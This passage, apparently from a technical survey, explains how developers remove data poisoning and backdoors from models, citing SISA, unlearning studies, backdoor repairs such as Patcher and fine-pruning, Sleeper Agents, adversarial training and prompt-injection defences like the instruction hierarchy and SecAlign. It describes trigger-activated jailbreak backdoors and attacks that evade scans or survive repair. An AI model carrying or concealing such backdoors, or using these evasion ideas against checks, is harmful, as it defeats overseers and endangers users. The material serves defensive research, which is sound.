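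If a developer splits a million examples into 20 shards of 50,000 and trains a separate model on each, removing one bad example requires retraining on 50,000 examples, or 5% of the data. Dividing each shard into slices, say five of 10,000, can reduce this further. The shard's model trains on the first slice, then on the first two together, and so on up to all five, and the developer saves a copy before adding each slice. If every stage makes the same number of passes over its data, the work is proportional to 10 + 20 + 30 + 40 + 50 = 150. When the bad example is in the fourth slice, the developer starts from the copy saved after the third and repeats only the last two stages, or 40 + 50 = 90. That is 60% of one shard's training, or 3% of the training for all 20 shards.

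The saving disappears when poison is scattered. With *K* bad examples placed at random among *S* shards, the expected share of the data in the affected shards is

1 − (1 − 1/*S*)ᴷ

When data is shuffled into 20 shards, ten bad examples affect 40% of it, 60 affect 95%, and 250 affect almost all of it. If all 250 came from one supplier whose data sits in a single shard, only 5% of the data would be affected. Grouping data by supplier would therefore suit an investigation better than shuffling it. Bourtoule and colleagues do something similar for privacy, grouping data whose owners are most likely to request its deletion.

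Accuracy also falls because each model learns from less data. With 20 shards and 50 slices, SISA handled eight deletions from a dataset of shopping records 4.6 times as fast as full retraining, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, it was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 deletions, and the correct label was among the top five predictions 19 percentage points less often. Starting from a pretrained model reduced that loss to about two points, but any poison in the starting model would reach every shard. If a language model were split this way, each of the 20 models would learn from a twentieth of the text, and every reply would require running all of them.

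### Adjusting the weights the model already has

Approximate unlearning tries to reach the retrained model's behaviour by changing the existing weights. The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs the training rule backwards on the poisoned examples:

*w* ← *w* + η ∇ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*)

The plus sign raises the loss on those examples, where training had lowered it. Nothing in the rule says when to stop, and too many steps ruin the model. A stronger method, SCRUB, adds a counterweight. It starts a new model as a copy of the original and makes this total small:

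average over clean data of (KL + ℓ) − average over poisoned data of KL

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the new model's probabilities differ from the original's, and is 0 when they are the same. The new model therefore stays close to the original on clean examples and moves away from it on poisoned ones.

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight such methods under generous conditions. They gave each method the full list of poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computing used in the original training. They used two models, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and GPT-2, a small language model with 355 million weights, fine-tuned to judge film reviews. The attacks made the classifier mislabel particular pictures, lowered its accuracy overall, or made GPT-2 answer wrongly whenever a review mentioned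 Disney. Another, harmless kind of poison added random noise that the researchers could later look for in the model.

No method matched retraining across these attacks. The table gives the results for the attack on overall accuracy, with 1,250 poisoned pictures and the full 10% budget.

| Model | Accuracy on test pictures |
|---|---|
| Poisoned, before repair | 69.6% |
| Retrained without the poison | 89.2% |
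| Trained further on the clean data | 86.7% |
| SCRUB | 84.2% |
| Last layers trained further on the clean data | 63.8% |
| Last layers retrained from scratch | 43.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 10.0% |

Guessing among ten classes would give ten per cent accuracy. Further training on clean data did well here but usually failed against the other attacks. Gradient ascent removed some of the poison aimed at particular pictures but lowered accuracy by well over ten points. Pawelczyk and colleagues write that SCRUB "completely fails" against the attack on overall accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with a gain of nearly 15 points.

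They offer two explanations, supported by experiments on much simpler models. Poisoned examples moved the weights further than the same number of random clean examples, so a small budget may not be enough to move them back. The shift was also nearly at right angles to the direction in which training on clean data pushes the weights, so more clean training would do little to undo it, however long it continued.

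*MUBox* (2025), a later comparison of unlearning methods, again gave each method all the poisoned data. The results were also mixed, with success varying greatly by the type and setting of the attack. Against flipped labels, a method that also pushes many weights towards zero achieved the best balance.

### When only some of the poison is known

Investigators rarely have a full list of the poisoned examples. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) varied the share of the poison that had been identified, in steps of a tenth. They poisoned 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures by turning a few pixels in one corner white and changing the label. Retraining without the identified pictures brought no improvement until they made up at least 80% of the poison. At 80%, 100 poisoned pictures were still in the data. The retrained model is therefore the right standard only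 if investigators have found nearly all the poison, and an unlearning method that imitates retraining has the same weakness.

One method, Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), did much better. It measures how sensitive the loss is to each weight, once on the known poison and once on the rest of the data. If the ratio *r* of the two sensitivities exceeds a threshold, SSD shrinks the weight:

*w* ← *w* · min(λ/*r*, 1)

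where λ sets the strength. With λ = 1, a weight that matters 800 times as much to the poison shrinks to 1/800 of its value. SSD restored the correct labels on pictures with the trigger when the researchers had identified only 50 of the 500 poisoned pictures. It also lowered accuracy on other pictures by an average of 8.9 points. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, modified SSD and cut the average loss in their own tests from 5.68% to 1.41%.

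SSD failed completely when Goel and colleagues swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs. This is probably because the effect of the white pixels depended on a few weights, some with ratios around 800, whereas the confusion of cats with dogs was spread over many weights, none with a ratio as high as 200. SSD also failed against the harmless noise in Pawelczyk's tests, even with a complete list of the poison. Its success with a simple patch is therefore weak evidence that it would work against more carefully designed poison. Goel and colleagues also assumed that the known examples were a random sample of all the poison, but an investigator may find only the most conspicuous ones.

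The 80% figure comes from one type of backdoor, and the threshold probably depends on both the number and the share of poisoned examples that remain. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) nevertheless repeats it as a general limit of existing methods. It makes sense to use the known examples to search for more before attempting any repair.

### Removed, or only suppressed

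A backdoor may remain in a model's weights even if tests no longer activate it. The best check is to compare the repaired model with one retrained without the poison. If ordinary errors make the retrained model give the attacker's label to 2% of pictures with the trigger, 2% is the target for the repair. A rate of zero would be no better, and might mean the repaired model has learned to avoid that label. Poor performance on the deleted examples is also weak evidence that the repair worked, because a model that had never seen them might still classify most of them correctly.

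A developer who cannot afford to retrain the full model can run the comparison on a smaller one. This tests the unlearning method but doesn't guarantee the same result at full size. The developer should also repeat the attack tests after every deletion, since an attacker can exploit deletion. *Hidden Poison*, by Di, Douglas and colleagues, describes poison that has little effect until someone removes part of the data.

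Pawelczyk's noise test can find traces that leave no visible misbehaviour. Before training, the developer adds random noise ξ to some pictures and keeps a record of it. After unlearning, the developer takes each original picture, computes the slopes *g* of the loss with respect to its pixels, and calculates

*I* = (*g* · ξ) / (ε ‖*g*‖)

where ε is the standard deviation of the noise. If the model has kept nothing of the noise, *I* averages about 0 over all the pictures. In one test with 750 pictures, the average was 0.346 away from zero before unlearning and 0.234 away afterwards, so about two-thirds of the trace remained. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.04. A more common check, membership inference, guesses that an example was in the training data if the model's loss on it is low. Most of the eight methods did well on that check while failing the noise test.

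Developers can also check a repair by fine-tuning the model further. They train the repaired model and a retrained one on the same small set of clean examples and measure the attack success rate as training goes on. If the rate climbs from 2% to 60% in the repaired model but stays at 2% in the retrained one, the backdoor must have survived the repair, because the new examples contain no poison. If the rate stays low in both, developers can add a few poisoned examples. Both models may then learn the backdoor, but if the repaired model learns it in far fewer steps, the repair probably left part of it in place. Without a retrained model for comparison, fast learning could just mean that the backdoor is easy to learn.

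## Repairing the weights of a backdoored model

Unlearning methods need at least some of the poisoned examples, and a company that downloaded its model from a stranger has none. It has the weights and perhaps a few hundred clean examples, often collected for testing. Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Selective Amnesia* that public test sets with published hashes can also serve as clean data. With so little information, each repair method relies on a guess about how the weights store the backdoor.

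### Why more clean training changes so little

The simplest repair is to fine-tune the model on the clean examples. This assumes that the backdoor shares weights with the ordinary task, so that further training on the task will disrupt the backdoor.

The disturbance is often slight because of the training rule. The usual loss for a classifier is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gives to the correct label, and the slope of this loss with respect to that label's score is *p* − 1. If a backdoored model gives the correct label a probability of 99%, the slope is only −0.01. A confident mistake would give a slope near −1 and move the weights about a hundred times as far. Zhu and colleagues likewise argue that a model that does its main task well has little left to learn from clean data. They found that fine-tuning could not guarantee the backdoor's removal, particularly when the clean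 data was less than 10% of the original training set.

Longer training moves the weights further, but not necessarily in a useful direction, as Pawelczyk showed with simplified models. However, training on extra clean text gradually weakened one of Souly's backdoors.

### Deleting the neurons that a backdoor uses

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) starts from a more specific guess, that a backdoor occupies a network's spare capacity. A neuron is the unit of a layer that computes one weighted sum, and in many image classifiers it outputs zero, and so is dormant, when that sum is negative. The guess was based on inputs with the trigger activating neurons that stayed dormant on clean inputs. The BadNets researchers had noticed this with pictures, and Liu and colleagues saw the same in face and speech recognition.

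To prune the model, the defender runs clean examples through it and records the average activation of each neuron in one of the later layers. The defender then deletes neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, and measures clean accuracy after each deletion. The first deletions change nothing, because those neurons respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs. Further deletions lower the attack success rate while clean accuracy holds steady. The defender stops when clean accuracy starts to fall.

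Liu and colleagues stopped deleting neurons once accuracy had dropped by more than 4%. By then, the attack success rate had fallen from 99% to 0% for a face recogniser whose trigger was a pair of sunglasses, from 77% to 13% for a recogniser of spoken digits, and from 98% to 35% for a traffic-sign detector. The backdoors stopped working only after they had deleted between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons, and a defender who does not know the trigger cannot tell when enough have been deleted.

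An attacker who expects pruning can train the model so that the same neurons handle clean and triggered inputs. Liu and colleagues therefore fine-tune the model after pruning it. Fine-tuning alone isn't enough either, because if a neuron outputs zero on every clean example, its gradients are also zero and fine-tuning doesn't change it. Pruning deletes such neurons, and fine-tuning can then change the neurons that the backdoor shares with the ordinary task. In some cases, the combination cut the attack success rate to 0% and lowered accuracy by only 0.4%.

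*Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021) assumes that the backdoor depends on sensitive neurons rather than dormant ones. Under this assumption, small, deliberately harmful changes to a backdoored model's neurons can make it more likely to give even clean pictures the attacker's label. The defender uses clean data to search for such changes, then prunes the neurons most sensitive to them.

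### Distillation and selective amnesia

Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) uses two copies of the backdoored model. The defender fine-tunes one copy, the teacher, on clean data. The other copy, the student, then trains on the same data to give the correct labels and match the teacher's attention maps, which show how strongly each part of a picture activates the intermediate layers. The method assumes that fine-tuning has already weakened the backdoor in the teacher, so that matching the teacher's attention maps weakens the backdoor further in the student. Reese and colleagues report that clean examples equal to 5% of the training data were enough to neutralise backdoors. If fine-tuning has barely changed the teacher, copying it does little to repair the student.

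Zhu's method, SEAM, makes the model forget both its ordinary task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the task. The defender first trains the model on clean examples with randomly chosen wrong labels, drawing new labels for every pass through the data. The model gives these labels low probability, so the gradients are large and the weights change quickly. For a ten-class problem, this stage ends when accuracy falls below 20%, twice the accuracy of random guessing. The defender then trains the model on correctly labelled clean data until its accuracy recovers.

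According to Zhu and colleagues, the wrong labels mainly change the layers near the output. The earlier layers keep most of their ability to pick out useful features, so the model quickly relearns its ordinary task. The backdoor should not return, because the recovery data never pairs the trigger with the attacker's label. They support this with an approximation that treats the model's output as a linear function of small changes to its weights. Under that approximation, random wrong labels maximize the forgetting of an unknown backdoor for a given set of clean examples. SEAM also requires recovery data that resembles the inputs the model will receive in use.

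Zhu and colleagues score repairs by "fidelity", which they define by the gap between accuracy and attack success rate. TrojAI uses the same name for a different measure. With clean data equal to 0.1% of the training set, SEAM reached a fidelity of around 90% in less than a minute. Fine-pruning, NAD and retraining with a trigger recovered by Neural Cleanse took about an hour to reach between 50% and just over 70%.

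Reese and colleagues consider SEAM and ETF-FT promising. The weights of a well-trained classifier tend towards a highly symmetrical arrangement, and ETF-FT's developers found that backdoors disturb it. Their method overwrites the last layer with fixed weights in that arrangement and fine-tunes the rest of the model on clean data.

### TrojAI's fidelity formula

A repair that ruins the model is no use, so TrojAI's organisers combined the reduction in attacks and the loss of accuracy in one number:

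fidelity = ((*A*₀ − *A*₁) / *A*₀) × (*C*₁ / *C*₀)

*A*₀ and *A*₁ are the attack success rates before and after the repair, and *C*₀ and *C*₁ are the clean accuracies. The first factor is the fraction of the attack's success that the repair removed, and the second is the fraction of clean accuracy that it kept, so a perfect repair scores 1.

Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Patcher*, compare their own repair method with ten others, and their results can be converted into fidelity scores. In one test, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on SST2, a dataset of film-review sentences to classify as positive or negative. They also planted a universal jailbreak backdoor, whose trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Before any repair, the attack success rate was 96% and the accuracy on SST2 was 95%. Mudjacking, an earlier repair method, brought these down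 to 34% and 92%, so its fidelity is

((96 − 34) / 96) × (92 / 95) ≈ 0.63

The table gives the scores of several other methods, calculated in the same way.

| Repair | Attack success rate afterwards | Accuracy afterwards | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 93% | 93% | 0.03 |
| Fine-pruning | 96% | 92% | 0 |
| ROME, a method for editing stored facts | 92% | 93% | 0.04 |
| Mudjacking | 34% | 92% | 0.63 |
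| Patcher without its KL penalties | 1% | 49% | 0.51 |
| Patcher | 0% | 93% | 0.98 |

Fine-pruning scored 0 despite its early success on image classifiers. Llama's neurons use a smoother function that rarely outputs exactly zero, so the model may not have the dormant neurons that fine-pruning removes. Mudjacking was also tested outside its original setting. Hongbin Liu, Michael Reiter and Neil Gong developed it for general-purpose models that supply features to other classifiers. Like Patcher, it starts from a single input on which the model failed. On SST2, its fidelity was 0.87 against BadNets but 0 against a newer attack called POLISHED.

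The formula gives the repair in the fifth row a score of 0.51, even though the model's 49% accuracy is no better than guessing on SST2, which has only two labels. The two factors therefore need to be read separately, with accuracy compared to the rate of guessing.

For language models, TrojAI's organisers replaced accuracy with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. The best entry in late 2024 had an average fidelity of 0.52 and left the attack success rate at 66%. The entry with the lowest attack success rate, 41%, also reduced the MMLU score to 25%, which is what guessing would give.

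Even 0.52 is less impressive than it looks, because the test included clean models, for which the organisers set the first factor to 1. The published averages imply that about four in seven models had a backdoor, so a program that changed nothing would have scored about 0.43 if fidelity was averaged over all the models.

The image-classifier round had better results. The best came from an SRI team, which trained a separate network to correct a classifier's activations without changing its weights. As the classifier processes a picture, the network compares its activations with those on 300 reference pictures. This method scored at least 0.94, while a simple pruning method scored 0.52 and left clean models with an accuracy of only 51%. However, the SRI team trained the correcting network on hundreds of similar classifiers, both clean and backdoored, and the network always has to run alongside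 the classifier.

### How Patcher works from one reported failure

A defender who knows the trigger can train the model against it on inputs that contain the trigger, paired with the answers the model should have given. Patcher is meant to make this possible when the defender has only the weights, one reported prompt and the model's harmful reply.

It first measures how much each token of the prompt contributed to the reply. Let *x* be the prompt and *t*₁, …, *t*ₘ the tokens of the reply. The loss

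*L* = −Σ log *P*(*t*ⱼ | *x*, *t*₁, …, *t*ⱼ₋₁)

is low when the model considers that exact reply likely. Keeping the weights fixed, Patcher computes how steeply *L* changes with the embedding *e*ᵢ of each prompt token:

*S*ᵢ = ‖∂*L*/∂*e*ᵢ‖

A token's saliency is how much small changes to its embedding affect the reply's probability. If a trigger caused the reply, the trigger's tokens should have much higher saliency than other words.

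The defender does not know how many tokens the trigger has, so Patcher divides the saliency scores into two clusters. It picks two centres, assigns each score to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its scores and repeats until the clusters stop changing. For example, the scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 1.8, 2.1 and 2.4 split into a cluster of four centred on 0.25 and a cluster of three centred on 2.1. Patcher treats the tokens in the higher cluster as the trigger. In the SST2 test, 85% of the tokens it selected belonged to the trigger, and it found 95% of the trigger's tokens.

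Next, Patcher builds a small training set from 150 harmful and 150 harmless prompts. It makes a second version of each harmful prompt by inserting the suspected trigger, and the correct reply to both versions is the same refusal. If the trigger has several separate parts, Patcher keeps them in their original order but varies their positions, because one report is not enough to tell which positions matter.

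Patcher then fine-tunes the model to make this total small:

*R* + *K*ₕ + *K*ₛ

The refusal loss *R* is the average of −log *P*(refusal) over the harmful prompts, with and without the trigger. *K*ₛ is the KL divergence between the original and repaired models' next-token probabilities on harmless prompts, and it limits changes to ordinary behaviour. *K*ₕ does the same for harmful prompts without the trigger. The original model already refuses most of these, and training it heavily on one stock refusal could damage the finer distinctions that help it resist ordinary jailbreaks.

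Gao and colleagues tested the method with each part removed in turn. The attack success rate stayed at 96% when they left out either the prompts containing the trigger or the refusal loss. Without the two KL penalties, the backdoor disappeared, but accuracy fell to 49%.

The researchers also gave Mudjacking the exact trigger. This lowered the attack success rate after repair only from 34% to 28% for the universal jailbreak backdoor, so Patcher's advantage there came mainly from its training. For POLISHED, the rate fell from 97% to 29%, which suggests that finding the trigger had been Mudjacking's main obstacle.

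### The conditions of Patcher's tests

In the standard tests, half of the 10,000 fine-tuning examples were poisoned, the models had 7 or 8 billion weights, and the defender had 300 clean examples. The trigger was the phrase "Current year: 2026" in all but one of the attacks. A large share of poison may produce an unusually strong link between trigger and reply, which would make the trigger easier to find. Gao and colleagues report near-zero attack success rates after repair when 5% to 60% of the examples were poisoned, but even 5% is a far larger share than in Souly's pretraining experiments. With only 50 clean examples, the attack succeeded 7% to 10% of the time after repair. The method also worked on a model with 32 billion weights, where the repair took about 23 minutes.

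Gao and colleagues then tested Patcher against five attackers who knew how it works. The first placed the trigger anywhere in the prompt, the second added stray symbols between its words, and the third replaced the fixed phrase with a type of situation. The fourth attacker's backdoor responded only to certain harmful topics, such as financial crime, and the fifth's had two triggers, either of which was enough to activate it. The attacks succeeded 72% to 97% of the time before the repair and 1% or 2% of the time afterwards.

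The result for alternative triggers generously assumes that the reported prompt contains both triggers. Patcher removed the more salient trigger in one round and the other in a second. A real report would probably contain only one, and the other might keep working until somebody reported it. None of the five attackers trained the model specifically to keep the trigger's saliency low. Such an attack would be an important test, because Khilar's simulated attackers defeated a weight scan by suppressing the statistic it measured. It would require control of the training process, which Gao and colleagues rule out in their threat model. They acknowledge that Patcher might also fail to remove backdoors planted by editing the weights directly.

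Refusal can also be the wrong repair. Whether a medical question is harmful can depend on who is asking, but Patcher's training set treats each prompt as either harmful or harmless. Language models judged whether the attacks had succeeded, and no human checked their judgments.

### When nobody has reported the trigger

*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, showed that a backdoor can survive ordinary safety training. The researchers planted backdoors in models, then applied supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which they found prompts that produced the bad behaviour and trained against them. The backdoors persisted, and adversarial training could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) draw the lesson in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* that standard safety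 training sometimes fails to remove backdoors.

Later methods have done much better on similar backdoors. In the SST2 test, Patcher cut the success rate of a backdoor modelled on *Sleeper Agents* from 99% to 1%, while ordinary fine-tuning left it at 96%. But Patcher was given a reported failure that contained the trigger, and the safety training in the 2024 study was not. Gao and colleagues also planted their backdoor in Llama and did not test Anthropic's models.

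Several methods try to do without a report. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* describes a method that searches for tokens that make harmful prompts look harmless to the model, identifies the neurons most closely tied to that effect, and prunes about 0.1% of all neurons. Across six language models, the attack success rate fell by more than 95% of its original value, and the models kept an average of 97% of their normal performance. The method is much more selective than the original fine-pruning, which had to delete most of a layer. It assumes that the backdoor depends on a small group of neurons and that a search can find something close enough to the trigger.

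*Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) dilutes the backdoor instead of locating it. It trains a clean model on less than 10% of the original training examples and merges its weights with those of the backdoored model. It also adds harmless text to each prompt, such as explanations of key words, to draw the model's attention away from a possible trigger. Attack success rates fell by up to 98%. The method assumes that the owner gave the original model to an outside firm for training and so still has a clean copy. Applications that use the repaired weights without the added text lose that part of the defence.

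For models that process both pictures and text, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Are Equal*, look for unstable processing. In a backdoored model, they found that a trigger causes unusually large changes in direction between the activations of neighbouring deep layers. For a token with activations *h*ₗ in layer *l*, they measure the change as

*I* = 1 − cos(*h*ₗ, *h*ₗ₊₁)

which is 0 when the two lists of numbers point the same way. A trigger in the picture mainly affects the tokens that represent the picture, and a trigger in the text mainly affects the text tokens. The repair therefore averages *I* separately for each kind of token, since a picture can take up hundreds of tokens and drown out a short question.

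The defender does not know the trigger, so the repair searches for the small change to an input's embeddings that increases *I* the most. It then trains the model to keep *I* low under that change while still giving correct answers on clean data. The two steps alternate, using 100 clean examples. Across 36 combinations of model, attack and attacker's goal, the average attack success rate fell from 98.6% to 1.1%. The rate was 0% in 32 of them, which implies an average of about 10% in the other four. The method assumes that unknown triggers disturb the deep layers in roughly the same way as the changes found by the search.

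### Whether removing one backdoor removes others

Bouger and colleagues asked whether a defender could use a known backdoor to remove an unknown one. They put eight backdoors in each of six models, which came from three families and had up to 8 billion weights. The backdoors switched the output to French or German, made its tone positive or negative, changed it to upper or lower case, or produced one of two fixed sentences, one of which was "MY NAME IS BOB". Each trigger was a sequence of three rare words.

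The researchers then removed one backdoor at a time by training the model on ordinary text. In 1% of the examples, they inserted the trigger but kept the normal continuation, which taught the model to ignore the trigger. Twenty training steps with about 200 triggered examples were enough. A control run on the same text without triggers left the backdoors working, so forgetting alone does not explain their removal.

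In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the upper- and lower-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Removing the "BOB" backdoor left the French one nearly unchanged. The two fixed-sentence backdoors were the most persistent. Their success rates stayed near 100% when the researchers removed other types of backdoor, and removing one of the pair did not reliably remove the other.

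To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues measured how much each removal changed the activations in every part of the model, then compared this profile with the one produced by removing the target backdoor directly. The closer the two profiles were, the more likely the target backdoor was to disappear, often suddenly once the distance between them fell below a threshold. In Llama 3.1 8B, the rank correlation between this distance and the remaining attack success averaged 0.93, where 1 would mean that the two always rose and fell together.

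The researchers propose that defenders plant their own backdoors and then remove them, in the hope that this also removes an attacker's backdoor. The closest test of this used Gaperon, a model family whose developers had included the French and German backdoors in the original training data. Bouger and colleagues later added a lower-case backdoor, and removing it also reduced the success of the French and German ones.

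However, all the triggers in the main experiments had the same form, and Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have learned just to ignore three odd words in a row. They varied the form of the trigger in a smaller test on Llama 3.1 8B, but left backdoors with more complex mechanisms to future work. A defender also cannot check whether an unknown backdoor has been removed, and the fixed-sentence results show that some backdoors can survive the removal of several others. Applying the method is therefore not evidence that a model is clean, though it might be worthwhile as an extra precaution if it reduces performance only slightly.

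### Repairs that wear off

Even a repair that brings the attack success rate close to zero may leave the model easy to corrupt again. In 2024, Rui Min and colleagues described the safety of many repaired models as "superficial". The models resisted the trigger at first but quickly relearned the backdoor when the researchers fine-tuned them on very few poisoned examples. Min and colleagues attribute this to repairs that leave the weights too close to those of the backdoored model, and they suggest additional training to move the weights further away.

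This matters most to companies that keep training a repaired model on new data. If the new data comes from the supplier of the original poisoned data, a few leftover poisoned examples could restore the backdoor. The fine-tuning check used for unlearning can reveal this risk if there is a clean model of the same kind for comparison, but a fidelity score measured immediately after the repair would not.

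TrojAI's final report, published in January 2026, lists complete removal of backdoors as an unsolved problem. Reese and colleagues write that the repairs they studied can reduce the threat, but none can guarantee that a backdoor is entirely gone. Patcher achieved much higher scores five months later, but in its tests the defender always started with a failure caused by the trigger. When no failure has been reported, defenders still cannot be certain that a repair has removed a backdoor completely.

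## Training models and filtering inputs against hostile content

Adversarial examples and prompt injection work even on models that nobody has tampered with, so removing poison or a backdoor does not stop them. A developer can train the model to respond correctly to hostile inputs, or add a filter that catches them before they reach the model. Neither defence changes what the system is allowed to do, so an attack that gets through can cause as much harm as before.

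### Training a classifier on its worst cases

Adversarial training puts attacks into the training data. Aleksander Madry and colleagues, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018), wrote its goal as one problem inside another:

min over *w* of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ℓ(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*) ]

The inner problem, the attacker's, is to find the change δ to the picture *x* that raises the loss most without changing any pixel value by more than ε. The outer problem, the developer's, is to find weights *w* that keep the loss low even after that change.

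Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the training program searches for a good answer. It starts with a small random change and repeats

δ ← clip(δ + α sign(∇ℓ))

Here ∇ℓ holds the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel value, and sign keeps only whether each slope is positive or negative. Every pixel value therefore moves by the same small step α in the direction that raises the loss, and clip cuts back any change larger than ε. After several rounds, the program pairs the altered picture with its correct label and updates the weights as usual. With seven rounds, each update takes about eight times the normal computation.

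Random noise is a poor substitute for deliberately chosen changes to the pictures, though it takes much less computation. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers. Suppose a classifier multiplies each by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results, and that ε is 8/255 of the brightness range (about 0.031), which is hard to see. An attacker who moves every number by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the total by about 0.96. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically change the total by 0.017.

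In Madry's tests on CIFAR-10 with this limit, an ordinary network classified 95.2% of clean pictures correctly but only 3.5% of attacked ones. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean pictures to 87.3% and raised accuracy on attacked ones to 45.8%. Later methods lose less clean accuracy. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, runs the same set of attacks on every submitted classifier. In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached 93.7% on clean pictures and 73.7% under attack, using a much larger network and many artificially generated training pictures. MeanSparse, a method that suppresses small variations in a network's activations, raised accuracy under attack to 75.3% the same year. On the larger ImageNet dataset it reached 62.1%, with a limit half as large. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would also level off near 90% on the attacked CIFAR-10 pictures, because some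 of the changes alter what a picture seems to show.

Adversarial training protects a classifier against the kind of change used in training. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, explain that a limit on the size of each change allows small changes to many pixels, whereas a limit on the number of changes allows large changes to a few. Stickers on a stop sign make large changes to a few pixels, so a classifier trained under the first limit won't necessarily resist them. Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh found in 2019 that training against one kind of change can even make a classifier more vulnerable to another. The search for harmful changes during training may also miss a worse one within the limit, so adversarial training does not give the kind of guarantee that randomised smoothing can.

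### Teaching a language model whose instructions count

Text has no natural equivalent of ε, the bound on how much an attacker can change an input. An injected instruction can be one word or ten pages long, and it need not resemble anything the user wrote. Developers therefore train language models on examples that show which text has the authority to give instructions.

Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI described the best-known scheme in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). It gives the developer's instructions priority over the user's, and the user's priority over any text from tools and websites. The researchers trained the model on both compatible and conflicting instructions. For compatible instructions, they split a request such as "plan a three-day trip to Rome on a small budget" across different levels and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once.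 For conflicting instructions, they placed an order at a low level that contradicted a higher one and trained the model to answer as if the lower-level order were not there. They treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as conflicting.

On GPT-3.5 Turbo, this training improved resistance by 63% against attempts to extract the developer's instructions and by over 30% against jailbreaks, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. The model refused some harmless requests that resembled attacks.

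An assistant that ignores every instruction in a document will fail at some legitimate tasks. If a user asks it to work through a to-do list in an email, it has to follow the email's instructions, which is appropriate only because the user asked. The ranking of instructions is also only learned behaviour, so there is no guarantee that the model will follow it.

Recent models resist direct attacks much better than indirect ones. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) cites OpenAI's October 2026 report that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks on the hierarchy and 97.13% of indirect ones, so indirect attacks succeeded nearly 300 times as often. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier model. One plausible reason is that a model can refuse a suspicious user, but an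 agent has to use the contents of a web page to do its job.

### StruQ and SecAlign

An attacker can try to make data look like an instruction by imitating the markers that separate the two. StruQ, which Sizhe Chen and colleagues published in 2024, reserves a few special tokens as these markers. Ordinary code removes any of these tokens from a document before the model sees it, so only the application can insert them.

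Code keeps the instruction and the data separate, as in a parameterised query, but the model still has to learn not to follow instructions in the data. The researchers therefore fine-tune the model on a standard set of instructions, data and replies. In half the examples, they insert an instruction from another example into the data but keep the correct reply to the original instruction. They sometimes put a fake reply before the inserted instruction to teach the model that a reply inside the data does not mean its task is finished.

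In tests on a Llama model with 7 billion weights, hand-written injections succeeded less than 2% of the time. The success rate of a program that repeatedly rewrites the injection fell from 97% to 9%. For a stronger program, which needs white-box access because it uses the model's gradients, the rate fell from 97% to 58%.

The training rewards only the correct reply, which may explain part of this weakness. Raising that reply's probability takes some away from all the others together, but does not push down the reply the attacker wants in particular. SecAlign, by Sizhe Chen and another group of colleagues, does both. Each training example pairs an input *x* that contains an injection with a good reply *g*, which follows the user, and a bad reply *b*, which follows the injection. The loss is

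*L* = −log σ( β [ log(*P*(*g*|*x*) / *P*₀(*g*|*x*)) − log(*P*(*b*|*x*) / *P*₀(*b*|*x*)) ] )

where *P*₀ is the probability in the model before this training, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the loss reacts. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training makes the good reply twice as likely and the bad one a hundred times less likely. With β = 0.1, the loss falls to 0.46, and most of that fall comes from the bad reply. Chen and colleagues report success rates below 10%, including for attacks much more sophisticated than those in the training data, with little effect on ordinary answers.

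Both methods require changing the weights, and they protect an application only if it puts every document in the part of the input reserved for data. The instructions inserted during training were mostly unrelated to the user's task, but a real attacker can write one that looks like part of that task. Adaptive attacks have since succeeded far more often against defences of this kind.

### Searching for new injections and training on them

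A fixed set of training examples becomes less useful as attackers find new wording. Large developers now use programs to search continuously for injections that work on the current model, and they train the model further to resist them. The search and the training are the two nested problems of adversarial training.

Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes an automated search for successful injections. In one version, an attacking model proposes an injection, the system under attack returns a score for how likely the injection is to succeed, and the attacking model revises its proposal. Google then measures the success rate on many different conversation histories that the attacking model has not seen. An injection therefore has to extract sensitive information from any conversation it appears in, which is harder than provoking any bad answer.

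*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Google DeepMind, May 2025) describes using such injections to train Gemini. The researchers generated a large dataset of realistic situations in which an injection sought sensitive information, and paired each with a reply that ignored the injection and did what the user had asked. They report that this lowered the attack success rate without significantly affecting performance on normal tasks. The report also makes adaptive attacks a routine part of testing. This matters because, according to SecurityBrief US, several existing defences had greatly reduced the success of basic attacks but did less well against attacks that adapted to them. Google also retrains the separate security models that protect its Workspace products, using artificial variations on known attacks.

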